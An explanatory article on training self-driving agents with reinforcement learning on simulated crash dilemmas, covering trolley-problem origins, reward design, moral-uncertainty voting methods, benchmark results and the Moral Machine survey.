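# Training self-driving cars on simulated moral dilemmas: what the agents learn and how far the dilemmas resemble real crashes

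## The forced-choice crash and how an agent is trained on it

Some researchers try to teach self-driving cars how to behave in a crash by training software on simulated forced-choice dilemmas, which are traffic scenes where every available action harms someone. For example, a car nears an intersection and cannot stop in time. Three pedestrians are on the crossing ahead, a cyclist waits in the lane to the left, and two people stand on the corner to the right. The car can stay in its lane, swerve left or swerve right. The program receives a score after each choice, and the researchers hope that with enough scenes like this it will learn to choose ethically. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the program learns from the scores and how closely the scenes resemble real crashes.

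### From the tram to the car

The forced-choice crash descends from a philosopher's example about a tram. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. She took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared this with a case in which a judge can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This also sacrifices one life to save five, yet most people find it appalling. Foot wanted a principle that would explain the difference, as part of an argument about abortion. She stipulated that anyone on the chosen track dies, though she remarked that in real life the man might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel and cling on.

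The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle "the trolley problem" in 1976, and a large literature grew around it. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, applied it to cars in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his tunnel problem, you are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

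Millar's case differs from Foot's in two ways. The person who may die is now the passenger, and someone has to make the choice in advance, when the car is programmed, rather than at the controls. Millar therefore asked who should decide as well as how the car should react. He argued that in many such cases the driver should decide rather than the designer, much as a patient rather than the doctor decides about resuscitation. Others put the question to the public, most famously through the Moral Machine, an online survey of crash choices. The training experiments test whether a program can learn the answer.

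### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error, without showing it the right answer. The agent tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. The state is what the agent observes at a given moment. At the intersection, this is the car's speed, its lane and the number of people in each path. The actions are the three manoeuvres. The policy is the rule the agent learns for choosing an action in each state.

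A person has to decide what the reward will be. Suppose the designers want the car to hurt as few people as possible. They can set the reward to minus the number of people hit, R(s, a) = −N(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action and N counts the people in that action's path. For the scene at the intersection this gives:

| Action | People in the path | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 3 pedestrians | −3 |
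| Swerve left | 1 cyclist | −1 |
| Swerve right | 2 people on the corner | −2 |

The policy with the highest reward swerves left here. If there were four cyclists in the left lane instead of one, the same policy would swerve right. In general, it picks the path with the fewest people.

An untrained agent might pick each action a third of the time, for an average reward of −2. Swerving left earns −1, which is one better than average, so the learning algorithm makes that action slightly more probable in similar states. Staying in lane earns −3, which is one worse than average, so the algorithm makes it less probable. After many repetitions, the agent swerves left almost every time.

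The agent receives only the numerical rewards, not the rule used to calculate them. If the path with the fewest people were on the left in every training scene, an agent that always swerved left would earn the same reward as one that counted people.

The table also treats every collision as certain. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises average reward, which can change the action it chooses. If each of the three pedestrians has a 30 per cent chance of being hit, because they may jump clear, the average penalty for staying in lane is 0.9, which is less than the penalty for a certain collision with the cyclist. Foot set aside a similar possibility to keep her example simple, that the man on the track might find a foothold and escape, but including it here would change the policy.

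In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) built something very close to this arrangement. When braking cannot prevent a collision, their component overrides the car's ordinary driving system and chooses between maintaining course, swerving left and swerving right. The policy is a small neural network that takes in 40 numbers describing the scene and outputs a probability for each action. After training, the car takes the most probable one. The network also has outputs for braking and accelerating, but the researchers block them, which keeps the choice forced. The casualty count from the table is an optional term in the reward, but in the main experiment most of the reward comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which action people would judge better.

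### One choice or many

Real driving is a long run of decisions, and each one changes the situation that the next one has to deal with. Reinforcement learning handles this by having the agent maximise a sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward twenty steps later is multiplied by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

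Suppose the agent now takes control twenty steps before the intersection, and slowing down carries a penalty of 0.1 for the lost time. If it keeps its speed, it reaches the dilemma, where the best possible reward is −1, or about −0.82 when discounted over the twenty steps. If it slows down, its reward is −0.1 and it hits nobody, so slowing down is the best policy. An agent whose training begins at the last instant cannot learn this, because slowing down is not among its options.

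Mbrice and colleagues train their agent on the last instant before a crash. Each scene is a single decision. The agent sees a situation, chooses one action, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation. This set-up is called a contextual bandit. Their settings include a discount factor of 0.99, but it has no effect because there are no later rewards to discount. They kept an algorithm designed for sequences of decisions partly because they intend to extend the work to decisions that unfold over several steps.

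Ordinary research on self-driving already works with sequences of actions. In *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2021) trained agents to cross a simulated junction without traffic lights. The agent receives 33 numbers describing the car and the five nearest vehicles, and chooses a target speed between 0 and 9 metres per second. It gains 150 points for a successful crossing, loses 350 for a collision and loses 150 for running out of time. A small penalty at each step discourages delay. The collision penalty is the same whatever the car hits and however hard it hits it.

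The reward values in that setup imply a moral judgement, even though nobody would call it a moral experiment. Ignoring the step charge and discounting, an agent that goes earns 150 − 500p on average, where p is the probability of a crash, and one that waits until time runs out earns −150. Going therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.6, so even a 59 per cent chance of a collision scores better than a failed crossing. The designers surely didn't intend this, and a trained agent will usually have better options than those two. But any reward that puts crashes and delay on one scale determines how much crash risk is worth taking to avoid a delay, whether or not anyone considered that trade-off.

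### Four kinds of training world

In the simplest training world, a grid, the car occupies one square, moves one square at a time, and does harm if it enters a square with a person in it. The grid does not model speed, momentum or tyre grip. Researchers can inspect everything such an agent learns, sometimes by printing out its whole policy.

Other studies have no spatial environment and describe each scene as a list of numbers. Mbrice and colleagues use 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its lane position, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. They chose features that CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, can also supply, and their paper includes a CARLA picture of a junction as an illustration, but the agent never drives in CARLA. It also never has to count pedestrians in a camera image, because the list already includes those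 counts.

In physics simulators such as CARLA, the car has mass and takes time to turn, and the program can receive camera images as well as exact positions. The scenes can still be contrived. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (Behzadan, Minton and Munir, 2018) modifies CARLA to stage trolley problems, mainly to record what human subjects do in them, but it also has an interface through which a learning agent could drive. The car accelerates by itself and can only be steered left or right, and the experimenter can add invisible barriers so that it must hit at least one group of victims or some other object. Each pedestrian has a recorded age, gender, group size and traits such as pregnancy or disability. Liu and colleagues used the same simulator for their junction, but their agent could always slow down. Whether a scene is a dilemma therefore depends on which options the designer removes, however realistic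 the simulator is.

Replayed recordings are the closest to real driving. Researchers take the logged movements of real vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and replace one vehicle with the agent. The situations really happened, though most are uneventful. In a plain replay, however, everyone else follows the recorded path whatever the agent does, so a pedestrian who would have jumped back keeps walking.

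### Two moral theories and a distinction

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total result for everyone affected, counting each person equally. For crash scenes, researchers usually simplify this to choosing the action that causes the fewest casualties. This leaves out a lot, including how badly people are hurt, but it gives every action a number, which reinforcement learning requires.

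Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better result, because they breach a duty or violate someone's rights. Immanuel Kant's version forbids using a person merely as a means to an end. Designers have to translate such prohibitions into scores. Mbrice and colleagues made "maintain course" the correct Kantian action in every scene and wrote an optional penalty of −100 for any swerve that hits a pedestrian. With that penalty alone, and with the cyclist counted as a pedestrian, both swerves in the intersection scene score −100 and staying in lane scores 0, so the car drives into the three people on the crossing.

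This translation draws on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Killing someone seems worse than failing to save someone, which Foot explained by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, which are generally weaker. Her judge may not execute an innocent man, because he would be injuring someone to help others. The tram driver will injure someone on either track, so he faces two negative duties, cannot honour both, and should do the least injury he can.

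Foot's reasoning is a problem for the "maintain course" rule. On her account, a car that stays in its lane and runs down three people kills them rather than merely allowing their deaths, just as her driver would kill the five by staying on their track. A theory that takes duties seriously can therefore reach the same choice as the casualty count. But software that takes control from an inattentive human at the last second looks more like a bystander than a driver, and a bystander who does nothing may really be only allowing the deaths. So the "deontological" answer to a scene depends on who was driving and how the danger arose, and a headcount for each path includes neither.

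### Three tests for meaningful ethical behaviour

A rising reward curve shows only that an agent has become better at collecting reward. Passing three tests is a reasonable minimum for calling its conduct ethical. The tests concern only behaviour, so an agent could pass them without understanding anything about morality.

The unseen-scene test checks whether the agent makes the intended choice in scenes it was not trained on. The intended choice is the codebook label, the action that a written rule marks as correct for that scene. Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenes, trained the agent on 160 and kept back 40 for the test. With only 40 scenes, each counts for 2.5 percentage points, and an agent that is right half the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent.

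An agent passes the relevance test if its choice changes with morally relevant features and not with irrelevant ones. A high score on the training labels is not enough to show this. The Kantian label is "maintain course" for all 200 scenes, so an agent that always maintains course gets every one right. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the Kantian condition as a check that their training software works. The casualty-counting labels are more varied, but "swerve left" is correct in 100 of the 200 scenes, so an agent that always swerves left still gets half of them right. A better test changes one feature at a time. For example, the choice should change when moving two pedestrians to another path makes a different path the emptiest, but not when a parked van changes colour. Which features count as relevant depends on the theory the agent is meant to follow, and people disagree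 about some of them, such as a victim's age.

An agent passes the road test if its conduct leads to fewer or less serious injuries in real traffic, or to a fairer division of the risk. This test is the hardest of the three to run, since nobody can stage a fatal dilemma with real pedestrians, and most of the available evidence is indirect. Mbrice and colleagues leave open how well their 200 scenes predict behaviour in practice. An agent could do perfectly on the other two tests and still fail this one if the car's sensors miscount the people on the corner or its tyres lack the grip for the swerve the policy selects.

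## Training experiments in which the reward encodes a moral theory

The most direct way to give an agent a moral theory is to encode it as a reward, as the casualty count and the Kantian penalty do. Mbrice and colleagues leave both off by default, but other researchers have made such scores the main source of the agent's ethics.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) shows that whether agents appear selfish or cooperative can depend entirely on whose losses the reward counts. Despite the title, its small experiment has little to do with cars. It simulates two underwater robots at a pair of leaking oil wells. Each robot can repair a leak or hold back. If both repair, each loses 2,000. If both hold back, the spill grows and each loses 3,000. If only one repairs, it suffers heavy damage and loses 4,000, while the other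 loses 1,000. When the reward was each robot's own loss, the agents learned to hold back, because a robot that did so lost less whatever the other did. When the reward was the combined loss, the same algorithm learned to repair, because the total was 4,000 if both repaired, 5,000 if one did and 6,000 if neither did.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that a numerical moral reward already "encodes a resolution to moral conflicts". If the penalty is 50 for hitting a cyclist and 1 for breaking a traffic law, someone has decided that hitting a cyclist is as bad as breaking 50 traffic laws. The reward fixes which harm is worse, so the agent only has to learn which actions lead to which harms, though that can be difficult.

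### Several theories at once

Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, so choosing one for the reward is awkward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tried to avoid the choice by training agents to act on several theories together.

The agent moves around a grid version of the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square to the right at each step, towards a group of X people. The agent can walk up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander. In other versions the agent can push a large man into the trolley's path, sometimes after lying to a guard who protects him, or can trigger a "doomsday" event that harms a great many people.

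Each theory has a choice-worthiness function, which scores every action in every situation. The utilitarian function counts everyone harmed. The deontological function counts only harm that the agent causes:

| | Switch (hits 1 person) | Do nothing (hits X people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −X |
| Deontological score | −1 | 0 |

The zero suits this agent better than it would a car, because the agent is a bystander beside the track, not the driver.

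Each theory also has a credence, the degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the credences to the designer, who might set them from a survey.

The obvious way to combine the theories is to multiply each score by its credence and add:

R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …

where C is a theory's credence and W its choice-worthiness. With equal credences, the agent should then switch whenever X is greater than 2. But the −1 in the deontological row is arbitrary. A designer could write −10 and express exactly the same preference, since the theory would still rank doing nothing above switching. Now the agent should switch only when X is greater than 11. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and got very different behaviour from what was, morally speaking, the same pair of theories. Utilitarian scores measure people harmed and deontological scores measure something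 like responsibility, and nobody knows the exchange rate.

### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for a rule under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Their first proposal, Nash voting, gives each theory its own neural network, which learns to vote to maximize that theory's total choice-worthiness. At each step, the network casts a positive or negative vote on every action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Every theory has the same budget of votes, which has to last the whole episode. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.

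One of the method's two faults is that it can be insensitive to the stakes. In an episode with a single trolley problem, neither network gains anything by saving votes, so each puts its whole budget on the action its theory ranks highest, and the theory with the higher credence wins. With 51 per cent credence in deontology, the agent lets the trolley run whether it will hit two people or ten. Ecoffet and Lehman also tested episodes with two trolley problems, a single budget for both, and an unknown number of people in the second. The networks saved votes when the stakes in the first problem were low, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

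The other fault is that Nash voting does not compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this with three options:

| | Push the large man | Switch (hits 2 people) | Do nothing (hits X people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, switching is second best under both theories, and it looks like a sensible compromise if the credences are close. Apart from minor artefacts, the trained agent never switched. It took the option preferred by whichever theory had slightly higher credence. In a variant where the networks were trained without information about which opposing theory they would face, they could not vote as tactically, and the agent sometimes switched.

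### Variance voting, worked by hand

Variance voting removes the tactics. The program computes the votes directly from the scores, after rescaling each theory's scores so that they have the same typical spread. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total choice-worthiness that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of those values over the k available actions. The spread is

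σᵢ² = average over states of [(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²]

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the deontological scores by 10 also multiplies their spread by 10, so the vote does not change.

Reducing the episode to one decision makes the formula simple enough to apply by hand. The figures that follow come from that simplification and are not results from the paper, whose agent has to walk across the grid first. As in the paper's training, X is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 10.

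With two options, the utilitarian scores are −1 and −X. Each lies (X − 1)/2 from their average, so their variance is (X − 1)²/4. Averaged over the range of X, this variance is 6.75, so the standard deviation σ is about 2.60. The deontological scores are −1 and 0, so their σ is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent switches when (X − 1)/2.60 is greater than 1/0.5, or when X exceeds about 6.2.

Now add the doomsday option, which scores −300 on the utilitarian function and −10 on the deontological one. It is the worst option on both, so the agent will never choose it. It still enters the spreads:

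| | Two options | With doomsday added |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian σ | 2.60 | 139.9 |
| Deontological σ | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Agent switches once X exceeds | 6.2 | 32.1 |

The new threshold is far outside the training range, so an agent with equal credences would never switch. An agent would need a utilitarian credence of about 78 per cent, up from 37 per cent, to sacrifice one person to save ten. With the doomsday square on the grid, the paper's trained agents also let the trolley run in many cases where they had previously diverted it.

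Something similar happens without any exotic option, because the formula averages the spread over all the scenes in training. The threshold therefore depends on which scenes the designer included. If X ranged from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 58. The agent would then let 50 people die rather than divert the trolley towards one, even though the two theories and their credences had not changed. For a car, choosing the mix of training scenes would itself be a moral decision.

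Variance voting handles the three-option problem. By the same method, an agent with equal credences switches once X is above about 3.3, and it prefers pushing the man over switching only when its credence in utilitarianism is above 80 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agent also chose the compromise, switching, when the credences were close.

Another voting rule would not remove every fault. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a deterministic voting rule must break at least one of three conditions: no single voter always decides, an option that every voter ranks below another never beats it, and adding an option does not change the choice among the others. Variance voting meets the second condition, unanimity, so it must break at least one of the other two. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that Nash voting breaks unanimity instead. Deleting the doomsday option before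 the vote works in this example, but a third theory that favours doomsday, even with very little credence, would bring it back. Drawing a theory by lottery at each step is worse, because a theory with 0.1 per cent credence would eventually be drawn, and once might be enough for a catastrophe.

### What the grid agents learned

Learning did contribute something in the version with the guard, where lying to the guard is pointless unless the agent then pushes the man. Standard Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best possible next action will follow, often produced an agent that lied and then did not push. It calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if a push would follow, but the deontological vote would block the push one step later. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training each theory's values on the action that the combined vote would actually select. An agent trained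 this way has to predict its own later actions, and a table of scores does not provide those predictions.

The researchers, however, supplied all the moral content. They wrote the scores, set the credences and chose the voting rule, and they gave the agent X and the credences as inputs. The agent learned how to reach the switch in time and what each move would lead to. Its behaviour changes with X, as it should, but also with an option it will never use, so it fails the relevance test. The unseen-scene test barely applies, because the maps of the agent's choices vary X and the credences within a familiar grid.

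The experiments also provide only weak quantitative evidence. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, and justify the single run by saying that their plots are qualitative. They recorded the agent's choices 20 times during each run and, where training did not settle, picked the recording that seemed closest to the equilibrium. Nash voting was the less stable method, and in one repeated version of the three-option problem it never settled. These limits don't weaken the arithmetic behind the faults, which is the paper's lasting contribution, though designers can learn more from it about voting rules than about how a car should behave.

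Ecoffet and Lehman kept the credences fixed, while the later *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how they might shift with the situation. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) apply several theories to whole sequences of actions. Their test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it, and their program chooses an action by planning rather than learning.

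### Adding justice, legal status and animals

Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended Ecoffet and Lehman's code with a third theory. Their version of justice draws on the ideas that everyone has equal basic rights and that people deserve different treatment according to what they have done. In practice, it is a column of numbers:

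| Harm | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm | – | −1 | – |
| Pushing the large man | −4 | – | −2 |
| Hitting someone on the side track | −1 | – | −1 |
| Lying to the guard | −0.5 | – | −0.5 |
| Harming someone who crossed legally | – | – | −1 |
| Harming a human | – | – | −1 |
| Doomsday | −100 | −300 | −100 |

Pradhan and colleagues set these weights by hand and give a short reason for each justice weight. Pushing the man scores −2, for instance, because it violates his right to life and uses him as a means to an end.

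The tests used two new scenes. In one, the side track holds a jaywalker, described as young, fit, male and of high social status, and the main track holds a group crossing legally. In the other, the side track holds an animal. The justice column depends only on whether the potential victims are human and whether they crossed legally, not on their age, sex or status.

In the jaywalker scene, the agent chose differently under justice than under deontology, although the two columns in the table look much alike. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to the added information about the characters, which probably affects the choice through the penalties in the table. Under deontology, letting the trolley run carries no penalty. Under justice, hitting the group incurs penalties for harming humans and for harming people who crossed legally, while hitting the jaywalker incurs only the first. The agent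 learned to treat legal status as relevant only because the reward penalized harming people who crossed legally. By setting that penalty at −1, the designers had answered the moral question of whether a jaywalker should bear more of the danger before training began.

In the animal scene, Nash voting reduced harm to humans but ignored how many humans were on the track, the same insensitivity to stakes that Ecoffet and Lehman had found. Variance voting responded to the number. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that variance voting is the better system for both single decisions and sequences, but they present the results as coloured maps without summary numbers, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The utilitarian column also gives every harm the same weight, so the animal counts for as much as a person, which few utilitarians would accept without argument.

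The scenes are still trolley problems on a two-dimensional grid, in which the trolley cannot brake and the agent stands outside it. Pradhan and colleagues plan to move to a three-dimensional simulation, which would make the driving more realistic but would not change the table.

### Ranked rules in 98 grid worlds

Another way around the exchange-rate problem is to rank moral rules instead of weighing them against each other. For *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 grid worlds in which an agent has to walk to a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals and robots. The designer lists the rules in order of priority, and the scoring formula gives each rule so much weight that a small improvement on it outweighs perfect compliance with all lower-ranked rules.

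In the worked example, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three people, or push one bystander onto the track to stop it. If "do not personally harm anyone" ranks above "minimise deaths", their weights are 200 and 1. By that formula, pushing scores about 0.004 out of 1, diverting scores 0.997 and doing nothing scores 0.995. The two extra deaths from doing nothing lower the score by 0.002. A score close to 1 shows that the agent followed the top rule but indicates very little about how many people died.

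Rosen and colleagues compared several ways of training. One agent received only a reward for reaching the goal quickly and unharmed. Another had the moral cost subtracted from its reward at each step. Two more learned under a limit on the moral cost, using standard algorithms called PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). They also included an agent that acted at random. These are three of the 14 results they report for combinations of a scenario and a ranking:

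| Scenario | Goal reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Moral cost in reward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic switch, fewest harmed | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Harder track layout (Switch7), fewest harmed | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, no personal harm first | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

The agent with the moral cost in its reward came first in all 14, as expected, since the cost and the final score come from the same ranked list. The agent rewarded only for reaching its goal often did worse than random movement, presumably because a random agent sometimes bumps into the lever. In the last row, random movement also beat both agents that trained under a limit. Training on moral dilemmas alone evidently does not teach an agent to act morally.

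An agent that is given a moral rule can still reasonably be said to learn something about ethics, since people also learn most of their ethics from standards set by others, and applying a standard well takes skill. The results partly support this view. The two agents under a limit had access to the same moral cost, but their results on the classic switch were 0.024 and 0.890, and even the best agent did worse on the harder layout. Learning to carry out a rule is an achievement for a program, and it would matter a great deal in a car. But the benchmark, which used three training runs for each method, measures how well an agent follows the designer's ranking and not whether that ranking is good.

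### A planner that changes rules in an emergency

de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, put the moral rule in a car with mass, speed and a steering angle. Their program does not learn. It is a planner, which works out the consequences of possible actions a few steps ahead and picks the best sequence. In ordinary driving, it scores progress along the route, traffic violations and closeness to other road users. If every available action leads to a collision, the planner sets those scores aside and applies a moral rule to the expected harm.

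Harm to a road user is the change in that person's or vehicle's speed caused by the collision, multiplied by a number for physical vulnerability. De Moura and colleagues then compare three rules:

- The utilitarian rule minimises total harm.
- The contractarian rule, based on the philosopher John Rawls, looks for the most equal distribution of harm and then reduces the largest individual harm, provided nobody else ends up worse off.
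- The egalitarian rule minimises a total in which unequal harms weigh more.

In the test scene, two pedestrians step into the road, the car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, and an oncoming vehicle appears directly in front. All three rules steered the car away from the oncoming vehicle and into a pedestrian:

| Rule | Change of speed chosen | Expected harm to pedestrians | Expected harm to the two vehicles | Speed at impact |
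|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Slow down | 3.90 and 0 | 0.36 and 0.69 | 3.1 m/s |
| Contractarian | Keep speed | 4.38 and 4.00 | 0.38 and 0.73 | 4.0 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Speed up | 4.91 and 4.60 | 0.43 and 0.82 | 4.5 m/s |

The car following the egalitarian rule accelerated towards two pedestrians because hurting both would distribute harm more equally than the alternatives. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this rule had worse consequences than the other two and suggest that a different formula might help.

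The rules agreed on whom to hit largely because everyone was assigned the same vulnerability. At these low speeds, the injury data did not distinguish pedestrians from car occupants, so de Moura and colleagues set the value to 1 for all of them. A given change of speed therefore counted the same for a pedestrian as for a car. Under the utilitarian rule, the chosen action has a total of 4.96, compared with 10.36 for an action that hits only the oncoming vehicle. If a pedestrian's vulnerability were more than about 2.4, the second action would have the lower total.

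The outcome also depended on how far ahead the planner looked. In tests without the moral rules, with the oncoming vehicle starting 80 metres along the road, a four-step planner began to swerve round the pedestrians, became trapped and hit a wall. A five-step planner avoided a crash in the same scene, but the calculation took 802 seconds instead of 60. So some dilemmas arise only because the program detected the danger too late. To create a dilemma that the planner could not avoid, de Moura and colleagues moved the oncoming vehicle abruptly within a single time step, which no real vehicle could do.

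### A learning agent that can also brake

*Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani, 2025) describes the closest of these experiments to ordinary driving. It trains a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, in the CARLA driving simulator. The agent's nine actions combine steering left or right with braking and accelerating. The agent observes the car's own motion and the distance, speed and type of each nearby object, and it receives a flag when the traffic signals are unreliable.

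The reward is a weighted sum of four terms. The largest penalties are for collisions likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and they depend on impact speed and on how vulnerable the other road user is. The agent also receives smaller penalties for harsh manoeuvres that endanger passengers and for damage to the car, and a small bonus for progress along the route. The weights determine how much danger to passengers the agent will accept to spare a pedestrian, but Vakili and colleagues tuned them by trial and error and do not give their values.

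They tested the agent in three scenes:

- At a junction with broken signals, it slowed down and checked for crossing traffic. When it could not avoid a crash, it tended towards side impacts with other vehicles and away from people on foot or on bicycles.
- When a cyclist swerved into its lane, it usually braked and steered at once. It still hit the cyclist in some trials, but at lower speed.
- When a child ran out from behind a parked car, it braked hard and tried to steer clear. It reacted too late in a few trials in which it was already committed to another manoeuvre, such as overtaking.

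This agent learned more than the grid agents did. During training it went from reacting at the last moment to anticipating where other road users were going. It also learned from the penalties for injury to slow down at broken signals, which the reward did not explicitly require. Slowing down before a dangerous junction prevents some dilemmas from arising. The agent's preference for hitting a car rather than a cyclist, however, follows directly from the vulnerability term in the reward.

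The evidence for its success is weak. Vakili and colleagues list collision rate, impact speed and passenger comfort among their measures, but they describe the outcomes only in words. In the cyclist and child scenes, they compare the agent with policies driven mainly by efficiency or progress along the route. An agent with heavy penalties for injury ought to beat those, and the comparison does not show whether it would beat a good emergency braking system. The trials also varied only the starting positions and speeds within each scene, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar situations.

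Vakili and colleagues warn against treating the result as "solving" moral decision-making. The simulator gave the agent perfect knowledge of where everyone was, which real sensors do not provide. The agent's caution could also create new dangers. It sometimes braked so sharply that a following car might have hit it, and the researchers note that it might stop in the middle of a junction, where other drivers would not expect it.

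## Surveys and driving-simulator studies of human crash choices

Designers who do not want to invent the moral scores themselves can base them on the public's choices. Researchers have asked people what a car should do in a crash, and have put people in driving simulators and recorded which way they steer. People agree on a few things, such as saving the larger group, but many of their other answers change with how the question is asked, which is a problem if they are used to train a car.

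### How the Moral Machine generated its scenes

The Moral Machine website has collected by far the most answers. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each scene shows a self-driving car whose brakes have just failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

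The website's software built the scenes from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each side had one to five characters. Each session had 13 scenes, in varying order. Twelve tested species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status, with two scenes for each. The other scene was completely random. In a gender scene, the software matched each woman on one side with her male counterpart on the other, such as a female doctor with a male doctor. In a number scene, it put identical groups on both sides and added characters to one of them.

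Three more attributes varied at random in every scene: which group would die if the car stayed on course; whether the choice was between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians; and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, against a red signal, or where there was no signal. Awad and colleagues calculated that the nine attributes allow about 26 million different scenes.

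Every outcome was a certain death. The website had symbols for injury and for an unknown fate, but it used them only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenes. Awad and colleagues concede that such certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The data therefore do not show how people would weigh, for example, a 30 per cent chance of killing three pedestrians against the certain death of one cyclist. A designer who wants a reward function that covers uncertain crashes has to get that judgement from another source.

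### The average marginal component effect

No visitor could judge more than a sliver of 26 million scenes, so Awad and colleagues estimated the influence of each attribute by averaging over all the others. The average marginal component effect is the average change in the chance that a character is spared when one attribute changes. For age, it is:

effect of age = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

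The percentages in this example are invented, but they reproduce two of the published results. Suppose that staying on course kills the elderly group in half of the age scenes and the young group in the other half:

| | Answers that spare the young | Answers that keep the car on course |
|---|---|---|
| Staying kills the elderly group | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Staying kills the young group | 71.5% | 28.5% |
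| Average | 74.5% | 53% |

Visitors spare the young group 74.5 per cent of the time and the elderly group 25.5 per cent. The difference of 49 percentage points, or 0.49, is the published effect of age. In the same answers, visitors keep the car on course 53 per cent of the time and make it swerve 47 per cent, so the effect of inaction is 0.06. This slight preference for staying on course does not distort the estimate for age, because the young are in the car's path exactly as often as the elderly.

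An effect of 0.49 therefore means that about three choices in four favoured the young. The figure also depends on which scenes the researchers included. In the main analysis, the young always faced older people. If half of the age scenes had set groups of similar age against each other, visitors could not have favoured the young in those scenes, and the effect would have halved. Awad and colleagues expect that balancing the data in this way would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the effects of inaction, legal status and being a passenger. The ranking of the nine attributes therefore depends partly on the mix of scenes, much as the threshold in Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting did. A reward that used these effects as weights would also depend on that mix.

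### What visitors preferred, and where

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They had a more moderate preference for sparing pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers. They also tended to spare executives over homeless people, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. Their preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine.

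Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, and the criminal ranked below the dog. That last result, which few designers would want in a car, illustrates that visitors' choices reflected their attitudes to the characters as well as considered views about traffic.

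To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

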